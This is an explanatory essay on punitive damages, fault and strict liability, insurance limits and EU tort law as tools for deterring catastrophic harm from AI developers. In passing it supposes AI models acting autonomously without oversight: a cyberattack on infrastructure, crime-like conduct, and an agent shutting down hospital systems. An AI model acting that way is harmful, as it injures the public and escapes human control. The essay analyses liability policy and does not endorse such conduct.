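# Punitive damages, European tort law and the deterrence of AI catastrophes

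## How damages deter, and why they fail when the harm is too large to pay

Punitive damages are money that a civil court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish the wrongdoer and deter others. They are a remedy in tort law, which governs when someone must pay for harming another person outside a contract. Courts in the United States award them, and English law allows them as "exemplary damages". Most other European legal systems let the victim recover only the loss suffered.

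Artificial intelligence is a new reason to study that difference. Some legal scholars want to use punitive damages to make AI developers pay for the risk of disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Their case rests on older economic work on how the prospect of damages affects a firm's behaviour before any accident happens, and at what point it no longer does.

Ordinary damages compensate victims by putting them, as far as money can, where they would have been without the harm. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP, Weil, a US law professor who has proposed punitive damages for AI risk, says that the right sum would in theory leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated and never being injured. Such a sum is easy enough to set for a dented car, but no sum can meet that standard for a death, though courts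 still have to choose one.

The liability rule determines whether the injurer owes anything. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for the harm even without proof of fault. Under fault liability, which common-law lawyers call negligence, the injurer must pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. Fault is the usual rule, and US law keeps strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

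England, Ireland and the United States have common-law systems, in which judges develop the law case by case. France, Germany, Italy and Spain have civil-law systems, which are based on codes. Their lawyers often use "delict" or "extra-contractual liability" for what common-law lawyers call "tort".

The AI catastrophes at issue involve either misuse or malfunction. In misuse, a person uses a model for destructive purposes. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the example of a model that can run a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. In a malfunction, the model does serious harm that nobody asked for. Two recent US statutes on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, describe such conduct. California's definition of catastrophic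 risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York's law has a similar clause on autonomous conduct that would be a crime. The most extreme catastrophe is human extinction, after which there would be no courts or plaintiffs.

### Deterrence by expected liability

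Courts award damages after harm has occurred, but damages prevent some harm because firms anticipate having to pay them. A firm takes a precaution when it costs less than the resulting reduction in the damages the firm expects to pay.

Suppose a company runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $100 million of harm. If it must pay for that harm, its expected liability is $1 million. A safety test that halves the risk saves the company $500,000 in expectation, so it will buy the test at $300,000 and turn it down at $700,000. Both choices are also best for society, because the test is worth buying only if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents.

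Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the field, states this generally. A firm spends *x* on care, an accident then happens with probability *r(x)*, and the harm is *H*. The social aim is to make *x + r(x)H* as small as possible. Under strict liability with damages of exactly *H*, that sum is also the firm's own expected cost, so the firm chooses the level of care that is best for everyone. If damages are below *H*, the firm takes too little care, and if they are above *H*, it takes too much or gives up activities worth having. On this view, compensation is the right amount for deterrence as well as for the victim, and anything more needs a special reason.

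Fault liability leads a firm to take the same level of care as strict liability if the court sets its standard at the best level, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing. The two rules differ in how much of an activity the firm undertakes. Under a fault rule, a careful firm never pays for the accidents that happen despite its care, as it would under strict liability, so it carries on the activity more than it should. This drawback grows with the expected harm that care cannot remove, so it matters in practice for AI.

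### When the wrongdoer may escape

The arithmetic above assumes that every injurer pays, but many do not. Victims may never find out who hurt them, or may find a lawsuit too expensive to bring. If courts hold wrongdoers liable only with probability *p*, a firm that causes harm *H* expects to pay only *pH*, so it takes less care than it would if it expected to pay *H*.

Courts can correct this by raising the award in the cases that do reach judgment. Damages of *H/p* bring the expected payment back to *p × H/p = H*. Compensation makes up *H* of that award, so the punitive part is *H/p − H*, or *H(1 − p)/p*.

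Suppose a factory dumps waste at night and does $1 million of harm, and its victims trace the waste back to it one time in four. If courts award only compensatory damages, the factory expects to pay $250,000, so it will not spend $600,000 on proper disposal. The multiplier is 1 divided by ¼, or 4. An award of $4 million, $3 million of it punitive, raises the expected payment to $1 million, which makes proper disposal cheaper.

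The idea of raising penalties to offset the chance of escape goes back at least to Jeremy Bentham. *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), the modern statement of the idea for punitive damages, argues that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. It allows one other ground, which is to strip people of the illicit gains they get from malicious acts. The principle fits badly with US practice, which considers how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is, since neither factor belongs in the formula. A firm that behaved appallingly in full public view would owe no multiplier, even if a less wicked firm owed a large one because it hid its conduct.

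This makes the argument hard to apply to AI catastrophes. Shavell contrasts the night-time dumper with an injurer who causes harm in a noticeable way, for whom the multiplier is 1. A disaster that killed thousands of people would be noticeable. It could still be hard to trace to one developer's model, for instance if an unknown attacker used a model that anyone can download, and to that extent a higher multiplier would still be useful. But in most of the scenarios in question, the problem is that the developer could not pay the full damages, even if everybody knew it was responsible and a court awarded them.

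### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because $30,000 is all it can lose. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because other people would bear most of that damage. The company may also spend too little on running the plant safely.

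Multiplying damages does not help when the harm exceeds the firm's assets, because the firm can lose only those assets, however large the award. A multiplier also lowers the level of harm at which the firm can no longer pay in full. If courts hold a firm liable one time in four, the right award is four times the harm, so a firm with $5 billion runs out of money once the harm passes $1.25 billion.

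In a footnote, Ramakrishnan gives figures that show how large the gap can be for an AI developer. Without further safety measures, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the risk to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. The totals in the table are calculated from these figures and do not appear in the article. They assume strict liability and a firm that cares only about its expected costs.

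| Safety regime | Cost ($m) | Remaining risk | Firm's expected loss ($m) | Firm's total ($m) | Society's expected loss ($m) | Society's total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | **60** | 2,000 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 200 | **400** |

The firm picks the basic regime, at a total cost to itself of $60 million, although the comprehensive one would be best for society. Choosing the basic regime over the comprehensive one saves the firm $145 million but leaves society as a whole about $1.6 billion worse off in expectation. The choice makes financial sense for the firm, because moving from the basic to even the advanced regime would cost it another $40 million and save it only $25 million.

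Shavell points out that a later judgment cannot take money a firm has already spent on safety. This makes precautions slightly cheaper for a firm near insolvency and in theory could even lead it to take too much care. With these figures, the effect lowers each total by at most a few hundred thousand dollars and does not change the ranking.

Under strict liability, the safety measures a firm chooses in this example depend on its wealth. A firm with less than $1 billion adds none. It adopts the basic regime between $1 billion and $8 billion, the advanced regime between $8 billion and $37.5 billion, and the comprehensive regime only above $37.5 billion. This fits the general pattern Shavell proved, in which firms with the fewest assets take no care and care then rises with assets. A firm also need not be able to pay the whole $200 billion before liability makes it behave well. Here a little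 under a fifth of the harm is enough, because the safety regimes come in large steps and the last one's benefit to society far exceeds its cost.

### Does fault liability keep the incentive alive?

This problem is part of Ramakrishnan's case for fault liability. Suppose a developer with assets below $1 trillion can release a model in one of two ways. The first carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the second carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion but is much more profitable. Under strict liability, the firm loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under fault liability, it may keep everything if a jury finds that it took reasonable care, and the safer release makes that finding more likely.

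Another argument for a fault rule is that it gives lawyers more influence over a developer's decisions about risk. The general counsel can tell the leadership that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against ruinous liability. Lawyers can't say this under strict liability, so the decisions drift towards businesspeople and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk.

This reasoning holds up well for a very rich developer. If the firm in the trillion-dollar example has assets of $900 billion, and the safer release lowers its chance of losing before the jury from 100% to 80%, its expected saving is 1% of 20% of $900 billion, or $1.8 billion. That would justify spending a lot on caution.

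The argument holds up less well for the firm with $5 billion. The article says that a fault rule gives this firm a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, with a strength that depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. This is right for the advanced regime, which costs $50 million. If that regime is the court's standard of reasonable care, the firm will comply, because it will then owe nothing beyond the $50 million, while the basic regime would have a total expected cost of $60 million. But if the standard is the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the firm will choose the basic regime, because its expected cost is still $60 million. No liability rule could get this firm to spend $200 million on safety, because doing nothing would cost it only $100 million in expectation.

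The next table extends the calculation to other levels of wealth. It assumes that courts apply the standard without error.

| Firm's assets | Strict liability | Fault, $50m standard | Fault, $200m standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1bn | None | None | None |
| $1bn to $4bn | Basic | Basic | Basic |
| $4bn to $8bn | Basic | **Advanced** | Basic |
| $8bn to $30bn | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
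| $30bn to $37.5bn | Advanced | Advanced | **Comprehensive** |
| Over $37.5bn | **Comprehensive** | Advanced | **Comprehensive** |

Fault liability deters better than strict liability for firms with assets of $4 billion to $8 billion if the standard of care is modest, and of $30 billion to $37.5 billion if it is demanding. This again follows Shavell, who showed that a fault rule begins to produce proper care at a level of assets below the harm, and that firms with less than this behave just as they would under strict liability. The advantage of fault liability is therefore limited to firms whose assets fall somewhat short of the harm.

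The $200 million standard in the table is the correct one because it minimises the cost to society. Yet the $5 billion firm is safer under the $50 million standard, because that is the only one of the two it will meet. A court could in principle make poorer developers safer by asking less of them, though it is hard to imagine a judge giving that as a reason.

Real courts are also less predictable than the table assumes. Suppose that a jury would certainly find the basic regime negligent and might find the advanced one negligent too. The $5 billion firm then compares $60 million with $50 million plus some share of $25 million, and it chooses the advanced regime only if it puts the chance of losing below 40%. It is hard to be that confident in a field with no settled standard of care. Uncertainty often has the opposite effect on solvent firms. Shavell reports that modest errors by courts lead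 such firms to take more care than the standard requires, to be safe.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, question the general claim in earlier literature that fault liability does better when injurers cannot pay. They observe that a fault rule may produce less care than strict liability. The bottom row of the table shows one way this can happen. A firm with more than $37.5 billion would adopt the comprehensive regime under strict liability, but under a fault standard set too low it stops at the advanced one because it gains nothing from further safety.

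Weil raises another objection in a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil argues that the test for negligence is whether the firm omitted a reasonable precaution, so negligence law cannot reach the decision to build or release a dangerous model in the first place. On this view, if a model fails in a way that present science can neither predict nor prevent, the firm has omitted no such precaution. Ramakrishnan thinks this gets the law wrong, and cites judges who have said that the decision to go ahead can itself be a breach of duty. A Pennsylvania court accepted that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that a club should not play on a ground at all if it cannot do so without creating a substantial risk, although the club won that case. Ramakrishnan also found no developer that had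 defended itself in a suit over dangerous model behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to foresee or prevent. The developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger legal argument, but the economic worry behind Weil's objection remains. A developer that spends the $200 million on precautions required by the standard still leaves a 0.1% risk of a $200 billion disaster. That is an expected harm of $200 million, which the developer doesn't pay for under a fault rule. If the release brings in $300 million, the developer goes ahead, although the full cost to society is $400 million. A court could prevent this only by holding that the release was unreasonable even with every precaution in place, which would require it to know a great deal about the model's risks and benefits.

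Ramakrishnan answers that the benefits spill over too. Much of a general-purpose model's benefit never becomes revenue for its developer. For example, a model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them as well as the people who exploit them. A developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit will hold back models that should be released. So the result in the example depends on whether outsiders gain more or less than $100 million from the release, and the case for fault liability is strongest where those gains are large.

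Another argument against strict liability for AI companies is its cost. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many accident victims already have health insurance or similar cover. Strict liability would make the companies insure the same injuries a second time and pass the premiums on in their prices, so the public could end up worse off even if accidents fell. This argument has force for everyday injuries but much less for a catastrophe, where neither the victims' insurance nor the company's would come near covering the loss.

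Ramakrishnan ends by calling for regulation before release, because liability after the event, including fault liability, is not enough by itself to deal with catastrophic risk, a conclusion the figures support.

### How much insurers could cover

If a firm's own assets are too small to pay for the harm, insurance might cover the rest. An insurer that must pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the firm's precautions and charge lower premiums for good ones, which gives the firm a reason to take care. Shavell found that this restores the right incentive when the insurer can observe the firm's care. When it cannot, insurance may weaken the incentive further.

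But a judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure. The injurer with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses that others would otherwise bear. If the AI developer's 1% risk is annual, a fair premium for $200 billion of cover is $2 billion a year, and 97.5% of that would pay for losses beyond the firm's $5 billion. No such firm would buy the policy unless the law required it to, which is why compulsory insurance comes up so often in this debate.

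An AI developer also could not buy insurance for a harm this large. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the ceiling on commercial coverage at about $20 billion. The largest single liability and property policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, run to the low billions of dollars, and some companies combine several to reach the low tens of billions. Weil's estimate in the AXRP interview was lower, with policies reaching at most around $10 billion. At the $10 million per life that US regulators use, $10 billion corresponds to about 1,000 deaths. On the figures Trout cites, the total surplus backing all US property and casualty insurance was about $1.1 trillion, so a single $200 billion claim would use up nearly a fifth of it.

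The $20 billion is what the market could cover, and actual policies offer far less. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which include many of the feared AI disasters. Limits on each claim reduce the payout further. Insurers have since begun to offer less cover. Allen (2026) described their withdrawal in September in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, and in November Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Those policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, so the exclusions matter here chiefly as a sign of how little insurers trust their own estimates of the risk.

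When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of insurers (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance had not fully covered. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) includes the further warning that no single insurer may have the capacity for harm on that scale. These warnings agree with what Trout found from the insurers' side, though they are not forecasts, since companies list even remote risks in such filings on their lawyers' advice.

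How many developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the disaster. Trout used developers' finances in mid-2025 to assess which of them a sudden liability of $20 billion would bankrupt. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between because they had little spare cash but might have raised more from investors. Trout, who works for a company in the AI insurance business, had expected insolvency to be the main reason for insurers to get involved, but concluded that other distortions, such as the race for market share, mattered more.

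That finding usefully corrects the picture of the $5 billion firm, and it has probably become more relevant as investors have put more money into the leading developers. But it concerns harm of $20 billion, the most that insurers could cover, and the disasters that motivate the AI proposals start well above that. A developer that can easily pay a $20 billion judgment may still be bankrupted by one of $200 billion, and a $5 trillion judgment would bankrupt any developer.

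Uninsurable risk is the risk of harm above some threshold, so large that victims could not collect an award for it from the developer or its insurers. Weil includes any harm that would leave no working courts, up to and including extinction. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. Weil's original paper put it at $1 trillion, far above any policy on sale. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggested starting with a low threshold and raising it for developers who prove they can insure more. A company that could show a $100 billion policy would have its threshold at $100 billion.

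Charging a firm for the expected harm can avoid this problem, because the expected harm is much smaller than the harm itself. Shavell describes a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of damage. The firm could never pay the million, but it could easily pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm, every time it pollutes. Similarly, the AI developer with $5 billion cannot pay $200 billion, but it can pay $2 billion, the expected harm under the basic regime. If it had to bear the expected harm of whichever regime it chose, its total costs would match society's, at $2,010 million, $1,050 million and $400 million, and it would choose the comprehensive regime.

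A tax authority could collect such a sum in advance if it could estimate the risk, but a tort court has to wait until something goes wrong. It needs what the literature calls a near miss, an incident that shows a catastrophe was possible but did either no harm or only as much as the developer can pay for. For example, an AI agent might shut down one hospital's computers for an afternoon through a flaw that hundreds of other hospitals share. Compensatory damages would cover only the harm from that shutdown. Risk-scaled damages, which a court would calculate from the expected size of the harm that could have happened, would also charge the developer for the risk to the other hospitals.

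## Why European tort law limits damages to compensation

In most of Europe, a court could not make the developer pay for the risk to those other hospitals once the danger had passed. It would award the people entitled to claim only what the afternoon's shutdown cost them. The other hospitals lost nothing, so they have nothing to claim. Under what lawyers call the compensation principle, damages must cover the victim's whole loss and no more.

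### How the rule entered the codes

The principle that damages should only compensate is younger than the wording of the codes suggests. *Punitive Damages* (Wagner, 2012), an entry in an encyclopedia of European private law, traces tort law back to Roman actions that worked as a kind of private criminal law. Roman lawyers later combined them with actions for compensation. Even in the nineteenth century, the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny thought that liability for wrongs served retribution and deterrence as well as compensation.

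Before Germany had a civil code, its law awarded higher damages for greater fault. Austrian law still lowers damages where the fault was slight. Suppose a passer-by breaks a shop window that costs €1,000 to replace, and the shop loses €500 in profit while it is closed. Under a rule like Austria's, a slightly careless passer-by owes €1,000 and a malicious one owes €1,500.

The drafters of the German Civil Code, which took effect in 1900, rejected grading because they wanted to keep moral judgments out of the calculation of damages. Under section 249 of the code, anyone who owes damages must restore the position that would exist had the harmful event not happened. Both passers-by therefore owe €1,500. The careless one owes more than under grading, and the malicious one still owes no more than the loss.

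France reaches the same result through the maxim *tout le dommage, mais rien que le dommage* ("all the loss, but nothing but the loss"). Article 1240 of the French Civil Code obliges a person whose fault causes damage to repair it, and courts use the maxim to decide how much that person must pay. Under it, a judge may not reduce the award because the fault was small or increase it because the fault was great.

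The Italian and Spanish civil codes count the victim's loss and lost profit as damages, but do not add a sum for how badly the defendant behaved. Article 1223 of the Italian code, which article 2056 extends to torts, covers both items as far as they follow directly from the wrong. Article 1902 of the Spanish code requires the person at fault to repair the damage, and article 1106 lists the same two items.

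Scholars who tried to write a common European tort law also limited damages to compensation, though with some hesitation, in two model codes that courts do not have to apply. Article 10:101 of the Principles of European Tort Law (2005) defines damages as money that restores the victim's position as far as money can, and adds that damages also serve to prevent harm. Wagner observes that the article leaves open whether prevention could ever justify an award above the loss. The Draft Common Frame of Reference defines reparation as putting the victim back where they would have been without the damage, which implies that they must not end up better off.

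Most European lawyers accept that damages deter, but they treat deterrence as a welcome side effect of compensation. In Shavell's model, limiting damages to compensation doesn't weaken deterrence as long as every victim sues and every injurer can pay. The dispute over punitive damages concerns the cases where one of those conditions fails.

### Deterrence without punishment

*The Current European Perspective on the Exequatur of U.S. Punitive Damages* (Vanleenhove, 2015) explains that civil-law countries are wary of punitive damages because the remedy pursues the aims of criminal law in a civil court. Lawyers in these countries regard criminal law and private law as fundamentally separate. The US Supreme Court has described the remedy in similar terms, calling punitive damages "private fines" that civil juries impose for reprehensible conduct.

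Law-and-economics writers reply that deterrence is different from punishment. Polinsky and Shavell's formula, for example, does not depend on blame. Wagner points out that EU institutions ask for dissuasive sanctions, not retribution. Most European criticism of punitive damages is aimed at retribution, so it largely does not apply to awards designed only to deter. Wagner suggests calling such awards "preventive damages" to distinguish them from retributive ones.

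Under that formula, the factory that dumps waste at night owes $4 million when it is caught for a spill that does $1 million of harm, because its victims catch it only one time in four. Its expected payment per spill is therefore $1 million, the same as the harm.

A judge rules after the dumping and has only one spill to decide on. Three quarters of the award then covers harm that no claimant has proved, and that may never have happened if the factory dumped only once. The economic argument meets the objection that punitive damages are retribution, but it does not explain why this defendant should pay for harm done by polluters who were not caught.

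A separate objection is that punishment requires the safeguards of a criminal trial. A criminal court can convict only on strong proof and under a law that already defined the offence, and the accused may stay silent. A civil claimant usually needs less proof. In civil-law systems, a vague standard such as "outrageous conduct" also looks like an offence that the law did not define in advance.

However, civil cases can include those safeguards. Many US states require clear and convincing evidence before a jury may award punitive damages. European states also let authorities punish companies without a criminal trial. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a regulator can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and the company can challenge the fine in court. The objection therefore bears more on how to design a civil penalty than on whether to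 have one, although fundamental-rights law limits the design.

### Who should receive the money

Even if the factory should pay $4 million, its neighbours should not necessarily receive all of it. Helmut Koziol, an Austrian scholar who helped write the Principles of European Tort Law, makes this argument in *Punitive Damages: A European Perspective* (2008). Private law settles what one person owes another, so its rules have to be justified to both of them. The defendant's bad conduct may explain why the defendant should lose the money, but it doesn't explain why this claimant should gain it. The neighbours' loss entitles them to $1 million. The other $3 million looks like a windfall or, in the civil-law view that Vanleenhove reports, unjust enrichment.

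One defence of the windfall is that it pays claimants for a public service. Vanleenhove describes how the United States relies on private lawsuits to keep the public safe and rewards claimants with punitive damages for bringing them. The reward matters most when each victim's loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit. This justifies giving claimants something extra, but not the whole punitive award. In the factory's case, a few hundred thousand dollars might be enough.

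A more direct answer is to pay the excess to the state or a public fund, as some US states do with part of their punitive awards. The factory's incentive depends on how much it pays, not on who receives the money, so in principle this removes the windfall without weakening deterrence.

Paying the excess over compensation into a fund creates two problems in practice. First, fewer claimants will sue if they can keep only their compensation. Suppose the chance that the factory is held liable falls from one in four to one in five. An award of $4 million then has an expected cost of only $800,000, and the court would have to raise the award to $5 million to bring the expected cost back to $1 million. Second, the parties have a reason to settle so that the fund receives nothing. At trial the factory would pay $4 million and the neighbours would keep $1 million, so both do better if they settle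 for $2 million. The factory then pays half of what deterrence requires. Letting claimants keep part of the excess would reduce both problems but would still give them a windfall, though a smaller one than if they kept it all.

Koziol's objection is therefore strong against the usual American arrangement but weak against a civil sanction, where the money goes to the public. It also shows why a civil sanction fits awkwardly into tort law. When the victim doesn't keep the excess, the claim for it looks less like private law and more like a fine requested by a private person.

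### Double punishment and unpredictable sums

A company that has already paid a regulator's fine may face punitive damages for the same act, repeatedly if there are many victims. The deterrence formula can correct for this by counting every payment towards the same total. If a regulator will fine the factory $2 million whenever its victims win in court, the punitive part of the award should fall from $3 million to $1 million.

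That correction requires someone to keep a running total. A single court hearing all the victims' claims could do so, but it is much harder for a series of courts in different countries, because the judge in the first case cannot know what later judges and regulators will add. For a company that sells the same AI model worldwide, this is a practical difficulty as much as a matter of principle.

The size of punitive awards is also hard to predict. Vanleenhove recounts how Stella Liebeck was severely burned when McDonald's coffee spilled on her lap. The jury awarded her $160,000 in compensation and $2.7 million in punitive damages. The trial judge, who had heard the same evidence, cut the punitive damages to $480,000, which was three times the compensation but less than a fifth of the jury's figure. The parties settled for a confidential sum before the appeal was decided.

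Since then the US Supreme Court has narrowed the range, holding in 2003 that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. European civil courts rarely use juries, so a European country could narrow it further by leaving the decision to judges who must give written reasons. Much of the objection is to American procedure, which a country would not have to adopt along with punitive damages.

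Awards would remain somewhat unpredictable even with the best judges, because the formula depends heavily on the chance of being caught, which nobody observes. If a court thinks the factory had a one in ten chance of being caught rather than one in four, the award rises from $4 million to $10 million. The court can learn something about that chance from how the factory hid the waste and how the victims traced it, but an award for an AI near miss would depend on the probability and size of a disaster that has never happened. Unpredictability is the strongest European objection to damages for AI risk, and it would apply just as much to a penalty paid to the state.

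### Compensation as the ceiling in EU law

The EU has no general law of torts. Its statutes create rights to damages for particular wrongs, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets them. The Court's older rulings seemed to favour deterrence. In *von Colson* (1984), a German prison had refused to hire a woman because of her sex, and German law appeared to give her only her travel expenses. The Court held that if a state chooses compensation as its sanction for discrimination, the compensation must have a real deterrent effect. This sets a minimum that rules out token awards, but it leaves largely open whether an award may exceed the loss.

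The European Court of Justice at first followed national law on awards above the claimant's loss. In *Brasserie du pêcheur* (1996), as Wagner describes it, the Court held that English courts must award exemplary damages when a state breaches EU law if they would award them for a similar breach of national law. The Court applied the same principle of equal treatment to companies in *Manfredi* (C-295/04) in 2006. Italian drivers had sued their insurers over premiums inflated by an unlawful agreement, and the Court held that punitive damages must be available for breaches of EU competition law wherever national law allows them in similar domestic claims. It added that national courts may prevent unjust enrichment.

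*Manfredi* required punitive damages in some countries and not in others, depending on whether their national law already allowed them. Wagner thought in 2012 that the ruling nonetheless seemed to put compensation first. The Court had still not decided whether claimants could receive more than their loss to help enforce the law.

Article 3 of the 2014 Antitrust Damages Directive entitles victims of competition law infringements to full compensation, including lost profit and interest, and forbids overcompensation through "punitive, multiple or other types of damages". *Manfredi* had required countries that allow such damages in their own competition cases to extend them to equivalent EU claims, but the directive now rules this out. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people. According to one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs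 that precede the binding articles, punitive damages should be avoided to prevent misuse of such actions. A recital cannot create a prohibition by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

The Court has taken the same position on data protection. In *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21, 2023), the Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. A man offended by the guess about him claimed €1,000. The Court held that a breach of the GDPR gives no right to compensation unless it causes damage, and that full compensation does not require punitive damages.

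Later that year, in *Medizinischer Dienst* (C-667/21), an employee of a medical service that assessed workers' fitness for work claimed €20,000 from it for handling the employee's own health data. The Court went further, holding that damages under the GDPR serve to compensate and not to punish or deter, so the seriousness of the fault cannot change the amount. In *juris* (C-741/21), from 2024, it ruled that courts may not use the criteria for GDPR fines to calculate damages. Another 2024 ruling (C-507/23) held, on the same principle, that a defendant's good motives cannot reduce damages below the loss.

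These rulings interpret one statute and do not establish a rule for all EU law, so states remain free to go beyond compensation in some fields, such as sex discrimination. But they do show that the EU prefers to separate deterrence from compensation. Under the GDPR, regulators impose fines meant to dissuade, and courts compensate the victims. This answers the objections about windfalls and double punishment, but deterrence then depends on regulators noticing breaches and imposing large enough fines.

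### What an AI victim can claim today

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, will soon replace a 1985 directive and change the EU rules that matter most to people injured by AI. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems used over the internet, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

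Suppose the hospital shutdown delays a patient's treatment and causes a lasting injury. The patient can claim medical costs, lost income and any other material loss. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The Directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes. The hospital cannot claim under the Directive for its own losses, because only natural persons can. People who have suffered only financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination need another legal basis for a claim.

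The patient must prove the damage, the defect, and the link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Proving this about an AI model could be very hard, so the European Parliament and Council made it easier for claimants. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The developer may then rebut the presumption.

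The developer still owes the full amount if an attacker exploited a flaw that made the model defective, so it can be liable for some catastrophes caused by misuse. If the developer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU, if it has one.

A developer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is close to Weil's worry about failures that present science cannot predict. The recitals weigh against the defence, stating that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Courts will have to decide how much this limits the defence. A developer that knows its models sometimes behave unpredictably will find it hard to argue that further unexpected behaviour was undiscoverable,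 but it could argue that the specific flaw behind it was.

National laws may no longer cap the damages. The 1985 directive let states limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. Without such caps, victims of a catastrophe can claim their whole loss, but a bankrupt developer still cannot pay it. The European Parliament and Council therefore allowed states to create compensation schemes for victims of insolvent firms, preferably without public money. Such a scheme helps victims after the disaster, but unless a firm's contributions depend on its risk, it does not improve the incentives of a firm that knows it will never have to pay in full.

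The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Directive originally said "after 9 December 2026", but a correction moved the start date a day earlier, as Reed Smith's client alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains. Older products stay under the old rules, which did not mention software. A model released in November 2026 would normally fall outside the new rules, although a later update or continued learning that changes it substantially can bring it under them.

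Member states must also write the Directive into their own law by 9 December, and many seem likely to be late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve states, including Germany and Italy, had draft laws, seven, including France, were at an earlier stage, and five, including Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament then passed its new law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that the law would cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim cannot rely on the Directive directly against a company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against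 the state for the delay.

Anyone outside the Directive's scope has to use other national rules, which mostly require proof of fault. This applies to the hospital if it has no contract with the developer. In France, it could claim the revenue it lost during the shutdown if it proved fault. In Germany, the main tort provision, section 823 of the Civil Code, protects interests such as health and property, but usually doesn't cover lost revenue alone.

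In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive to make fault claims easier. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have allowed courts to presume that an AI system caused the damage and to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal, and officially did so in October 2025. The directive would have helped victims with proof but would not have provided for larger awards, because it left the calculation of damages to national law.

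### The Parliament's study on deterrence

The Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a study of the proposal while it was still formally pending. The study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator answerable to the victim, as a way to secure compensation. It found no measurable effect of product liability on what manufacturers spend on safety, and credited reputation and safety regulation instead. When two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within months of each other, for example, investors drove down the company's share price long before any court could penalise it.

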